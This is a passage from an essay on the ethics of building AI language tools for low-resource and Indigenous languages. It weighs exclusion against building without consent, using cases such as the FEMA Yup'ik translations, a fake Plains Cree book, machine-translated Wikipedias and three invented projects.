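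Another criticism is that participation can make a decision look shared when outsiders have already made it. The Puno Quechua team chose the unrestricted CC0 licence before collecting the speech, so volunteers who disliked it could only decline to take part. The licence had to be chosen early, because nobody can give informed consent to a licence that hasn't been chosen yet. Whether the criticism applies therefore depends on who chose it. The project had a local community group as a partner by then, but the published account does not show whether the group chose CC0 or had any alternatives to consider.

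People can also contribute work to a project and have no say over the result. In 2023, the nonprofit behind iNaturalist, an app for identifying plants and animals, contacted Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator in British Columbia. She compiled a list of plant names in Kwak'wala, but the nonprofit then told her that it couldn't upload them (Feakins, 2026, *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink*).

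Some developers try to avoid this problem by waiting for communities to approach them. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, co-founded First Languages AI Reality, which is working on four Indigenous languages, including Kwak'wala. "We don't recruit," he told Feakins. Waiting makes a community less likely to agree to something it never wanted. But communities with no contacts in technology may never ask, and the Mohawk school got its verb program because of a phone call.

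Critics also say participation is slow. Marivate defends "slow AI", in which researchers make one carefully checked dataset for a local need instead of scraping millions of words. He worries that researchers could become so afraid of doing harm that they stop working on these languages.

But participatory projects can be fast. Vavanagi collected its second batch of sentences in three days, and Te Hiku Media's Māori recording drive took ten days. Both drew on groups that people already belonged to, whereas an outsider may need years to build a relationship with speakers. That delay is a serious difficulty for SENĆOŦEN, which had only five speakers in the 2016 census, although people who work on these languages dispute the census figures. A funder in a hurry would probably do better to support a school or language group that speakers already trust than to set up a new project and look for participants.

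## Is it worse to leave a language out or to build without consent?

Leaving a language out is worse when people urgently need something they can't get in another language. Building without consent is worse when the tool could expose or imitate someone, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. The evidence of harm is weaker on both sides than advocates suggest. Speakers have described what they lose without translation, but hardly anyone has measured those losses. Harm from bad text is better documented, although the best-known case, in Alaska, may have had nothing to do with AI.

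### The case for building

Meta AI (2022) argued that billions of people were "being left out" because they could not easily use most of the internet in their own language. Later that year, Meta published a model that translates between 202 languages, when widely available systems supported about 130. (The 202 include a few languages twice because people write them in two scripts.) *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) justifies the project partly by pointing out that about 26% of internet users speak English but 64% of websites are in it.

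They also interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages, for an hour and a half each on average. More than half feared that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to use them. An Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would lead more people to write in Igbo. A Tigrinya speaker said that less than a fifth of people in Ethiopia had internet access, and that poor translation kept even those people from much of what was online. Another interviewee described older people who had relied on younger relatives for translated health information during the COVID-19 pandemic.

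Most of the 44 were immigrants in the United States or Europe, and 17 worked in technology. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that such people have heard more criticism of technology and may take a more balanced view of it. That may be true, but an immigrant who works in technology is unlikely to be among the people who can't read the health advice.

The interviews also could not substitute for permission, because most of the model's languages had no speaker among the interviewees. Meta cited interviewees' wish for transparency as a reason for releasing everything openly, but a speaker can want to know what a company is doing without wanting it to share the result with strangers.

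Some advocates argue that languages without technology will fall out of use. The European Language Resources Association predicted this in a conference's 2019 call for participation. Gerald Roche, an anthropologist who works on Tibet's smaller languages, is sceptical. In Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024), he writes that AI will do nothing about the "privilege and conceit" behind language endangerment, and that speakers of these languages are typically shut out of politics. A lack of tools could still speed up a decline that has other causes, but nobody seems to have shown that adding a language to a translation tool leads more parents to speak it to their children.

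The argument about waiting is stronger, because no council or ministry can consent for all the speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. A developer who waits for community consent is in practice choosing to leave them out. This doesn't excuse a developer who never looked for anyone to ask. Meta could have approached Māori institutions about te reo, for example, and a developer can always ask the individuals whose voices it uses.

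More languages have tools now than in 2022, but the quality is uneven. Meta's newer speech recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages. Translation models are often much better at translating from a language than into it. Pine and the two organisations that wrote the 2026 guidance on AI and Indigenous languages warn that companies may demonstrate a tool in English without explaining that they can't yet match its quality in any Indigenous language.

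### The case for restraint

Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere*, agrees that NLP neglects most languages. Of 9,602 abstracts from the field's leading conferences and journals, more than 80% named no language, and those papers were nearly always about English. Only 11 abstracts mentioned an Indigenous language of North America. Schwartz finds this unacceptable, but argues that Indigenous languages are not merely very low-resource languages. Each belongs to a people with political rights, and outside researchers have long treated such peoples as data.

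Schwartz wants the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, to adopt four obligations:

1. **Cognizance:** researchers learn about colonisation, and about how the community understands knowledge, before they start.
2. **Beneficence:** the project delivers something concrete that the community has asked for.
3. **Accountability:** researchers build a relationship with the community's governing body before the project begins, then report to it regularly, much as they would to a funder.
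4. **Non-maleficence:** researchers look for possible harm well in advance and stay away if they can't avoid it, because "it is better to not engage than to cause harm".

The last obligation is the most contestable. Schwartz takes it from medicine, where "do no harm" does not rule out surgery, because a patient can agree to a risk when the illness is worse. The rule covers harm that research causes, but not harm that continues because nobody did the research. This is reasonable for an academic who wants data for a paper the community might never miss, but less so for the only team able to translate storm warnings.

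Schwartz was writing only about Indigenous languages, whose speakers often have a governing body to report to. At the time, Schwartz was also working on software for Yupik, an Alaska Native language. The paper is therefore better read as setting conditions for building language technology than as an argument against it.

A separate complaint concerns data colonialism, a term *IKTRACE* (2026) uses for outsiders profiting from Indigenous information without the community's control or benefit. A better tool can address Schwartz's worry about harm, but even a flawless translator could be colonial in this sense. *IKTRACE* cites the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it.

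Some people object both to being left out and to technology built without their consent. Sara Child, the Kwakiutl educator whose plant names iNaturalist could not upload, told Feakins that Indigenous languages were "still getting left behind in this next colonial wave". She thinks technology could help, but only if Indigenous people are in control, so a company would misunderstand her if it either left Kwak'wala alone or scraped it.

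### Unintelligible disaster advice in Alaska

In September 2022, the remains of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate its advice on applying for aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. *Lost in translation* (2023), the original report by local radio station KYUK, found that speakers couldn't understand the translations. In one document, the text for "State News Desk" meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". An Iñupiaq brochure was written in the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, but Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

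Pine and the two organisations list this among the harms of AI, citing KYUK and saying the text is "believed to be AI-translated". But KYUK's report doesn't mention AI. The linguist Gary Holton found that whole phrases in the Yup'ik documents came from folklore and interviews recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. A translation of that collection was on the Alaska Native Language Center's website, according to *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023). The company never explained what had happened. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) reports that the company's chief executive later said it had overhauled how it vets translators. This suggests that a person may have been responsible.

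The practical harm is also uncertain. FEMA told Thiessen the errors had not kept anyone from getting aid, and Holton said many residents could struggle through the English. But Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former official, told KYUK that people were being denied services. The insult is much clearer. Sweeney's mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language, and now the government was handing out gibberish as if it were that language. Holton was also offended that somebody had scrambled the words of people's grandparents, which were online for others to learn from.

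The case is therefore weak evidence about machine translation, but it illustrates well what happens when a buyer can't read the translations it has bought. One FEMA employee thought the Iñupiaq text looked strange, but spoke neither language. FEMA has since told High Country News (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?*) that it uses only Alaska-based companies for these languages and requires a second review of every translation. A fluent reviewer would have caught the 2022 errors almost at once, whether a person or a machine had made them.

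After another typhoon in October 2025, a Minnesota company that combines AI with human translators began contacting Yup'ik speakers. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska. Julia Jimmie, who had spotted the nonsense in 2022, doubted that AI could handle Yup'ik. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law in Fairbanks, worried that companies would train AI on Indigenous translators' work and then no longer need them. Reviewing the finished text would address Jimmie's concern about quality, but not Hill-Pennington's concern about how companies use translators' work.

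### An invented Plains Cree author

Amazon sold a book called *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, credited to Thomas Bear. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN* found no trace of him. The Cree instructor Kevin Lewis saw within seconds that most of the words in a sample were mistranslated or made up. The title was also suspicious, because Cree does not really have adjectives.

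Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, checked the series' Plains Cree entries for the supposedly most common verbs and nouns. In *AI*, Arppe (2024) judged five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns entirely wrong. The entries translated *amisk*, "beaver", as "time", and gave *niteh*, a noun meaning "my heart", as the verb "want". He first feared that someone had copied his laboratory's dictionary, but found no sign of direct copying. He then asked ChatGPT for common Cree verbs and got similar nonsense.

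AI probably wrote the books, though the evidence is circumstantial. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as 100% AI-generated, but such detectors are unreliable. Newer models may also know more Cree than the one Arppe tried in 2024. Amazon removed the adjectives book after APTN News contacted the company, but a similar Ojibwe series disappeared and returned under new listings. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* quotes a warning that new learners could be hurt and discouraged when they try to use what they learned.

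This case only partly fits either position. Nobody set out to build a Cree tool without consent. A general chatbot had learned enough Cree to convince a beginner but not enough to be accurate. An advocate of inclusion could say it needed more and better Cree data, and a critic could say it should not have written Cree at all. Blocking Cree output would have protected learners immediately, without more data collection.

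### Machine-translated Wikipedias

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported a similar problem on a larger scale. Volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the Inuktitut edition and found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences.

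The Greenlandic edition had so much machine-translated nonsense that Wikipedia's Language Committee decided in September 2025 to close it. According to the committee's comment, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. One administrator was left deleting the nonsense. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, many of the pages looked plausible only to people who could not read Greenlandic.

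The committee decided that having no edition was better than having a bad one, and moved the remaining text to a site for trial editions in case Greenlanders want it later. The committee mentioned a "seemingly negative attitude" to the project in Greenland, which is some evidence that readers would not miss the edition. The choice was fairly easy because almost nobody was using it. Closing a Yoruba Wikipedia with active editors would be much harder to justify.

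Meta's translation project had offered its model to Wikipedia editors so they could write articles faster in languages other systems did not support. The model covers neither Greenlandic nor Inuktitut, so it did not cause the trouble in those editions. But the plan depended on fluent editors to correct the drafts, and the Greenlandic edition had hardly any.

### Why errors do more damage in small languages

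A bad sentence in a large language reaches many people who can see that it is wrong, but in a language with few fluent speakers, most people looking for written material online may be learners, who can't tell. Those who can are often the elders and teachers who already do the rest of the language work. Checking a false dictionary takes them away from teaching, and learners who have memorised its errors must unlearn them.

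Bad text also has more influence on future software when a language has little text online. Suppose the web has 500 good pages in Kelmi, the invented language from the mountain valley, and somebody adds 1,000 machine-translated ones. A model trained on all of them would get two-thirds of its Kelmi from machine translation. If people then used that model to write more pages, the proportion would rise. Adding 1,000 bad pages in English would make no noticeable difference.

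Something like this has already happened to Yiddish. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages that researchers use to train models. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, so more than half of the collection was apparently not Yiddish written by a person. Some languages depend even more on Wikipedia. A 2022 German study cited by MIT Technology Review found that it was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 of them.

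Developers can break the cycle if they check what they collect. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered every non-English edition and removed a large share of the text, including articles by bots and passages in the wrong language. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the unfiltered text, and the weakest editions gained the most. These studies support the claim that bad text makes worse models, but the further claim that it pushes languages towards extinction is still a prediction.

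### How strong is the evidence of harm from absence?

Most of it is testimony, like that of the Tigrinya speaker. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* describes a more symbolic harm. Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother speaks Fon, found that a popular AI model called it "a fictional language", although millions of people in Benin and nearby countries speak it. This is insulting and may put people off using the software, but it doesn't show that anyone missed medical care.

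The most serious example of harm from leaving a language out comes from content moderation in Burmese, which has tens of millions of speakers. Reuters reported in August 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, when it already had millions of users in Myanmar. Facebook's translation tool had turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. Later in 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

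This is strong evidence that neglecting a language can be dangerous, but the company's main failure was hiring too few people, and no community had blocked it by refusing to share data. The case supports a duty for companies to be able to read any language in which they run a large social network, which is much narrower than a duty to build tools for all 7,000 languages.

Stronger evidence would be hard to get. People whose languages lack technology are often also poor, rural and badly connected, so a translator would remove only one of their difficulties. People who could not read a storm warning are also unlikely to appear in a survey about language technology. Researchers could compare similar clinics before and after one of them adopts a translator, or check how many people act on a warning in each language. Until someone does, the size of the harm is a guess, though it would be a mistake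 to treat it as zero.

### A spellchecker, an elder's voice and a medical translator

The two positions disagree less about particular tools than about technology in general. Here are three invented projects:

| Project | The case for building | The case for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A university makes a spellchecker from public news articles in a language with five million speakers | Build it and release it free | Find out whether speakers want it, and whose spelling it should use |
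| A school clones the voice of a dead elder from recordings made in 1995, in a language with 12 fluent speakers | Build it if learners have too few voices to hear | Don't, unless the elder had agreed to it and the family and community also agree |
| An aid organisation builds a medical translator for refugees | Build it quickly | Test it with speakers first, and use interpreters where possible |

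The university should probably build the spellchecker. It needs a list of words and how often they occur, which reveals almost nothing about the people who wrote the articles. No single body is likely to speak for five million people, and anyone who dislikes the tool can turn it off. The main risk is that the software would treat one group's spelling as correct, which German dialect speakers worried about. The university can reduce this risk by accepting common variants. It should also make sure that the news sites it uses don't publish machine translations. Critics of data colonialism would also object if a company sold the spellchecker back to the people whose writing it came from.

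The school should not clone the elder's voice. A person who agreed to be recorded in 1995 could not have expected software to make her say new sentences. The usual arguments for building are also weak here, because nobody needs this voice to see a doctor or read a warning. Learners can still listen to the original stories, and a living speaker may be willing to record speech for a synthetic voice. Waiting would do little harm, since the recordings will still exist next year. If the elder were alive and had suggested the idea herself, with her community's support, the school could go ahead under either position.

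The refugees are the hardest case. *AI and Endangered Languages* mentions people who relied on AI translation to cross borders or get medical attention and later found it was wrong, though it gives no figures. Suppose that 60 patients at a clinic can't communicate with the staff. An AI translator works for 54 of them but makes a dangerous mistake with the other six that nobody notices. That is better than nothing for most patients, but worse than a telephone interpreter who could reach nearly all of them by the next day. The clinic should use the interpreter for anything that can wait, and the AI translator for emergencies and simple matters such as appointment times.

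The government of the country the refugees fled can't reasonably consent for them, and they may have no council of their own. A refugee association could advise on the project, and paid volunteers could supply the training data. The clinic shouldn't collect that data from patients during appointments, because a person in pain who needs a doctor is not free to refuse.

The remaining disagreement is over whether to release the translator publicly. Meta published its translation models so that others could build on them, and another aid group might well find this one useful. But the government the refugees fled could also use it to read their messages. The aid organisation can avoid this by keeping the translator on the clinics' own computers and sharing it only with groups it trusts.
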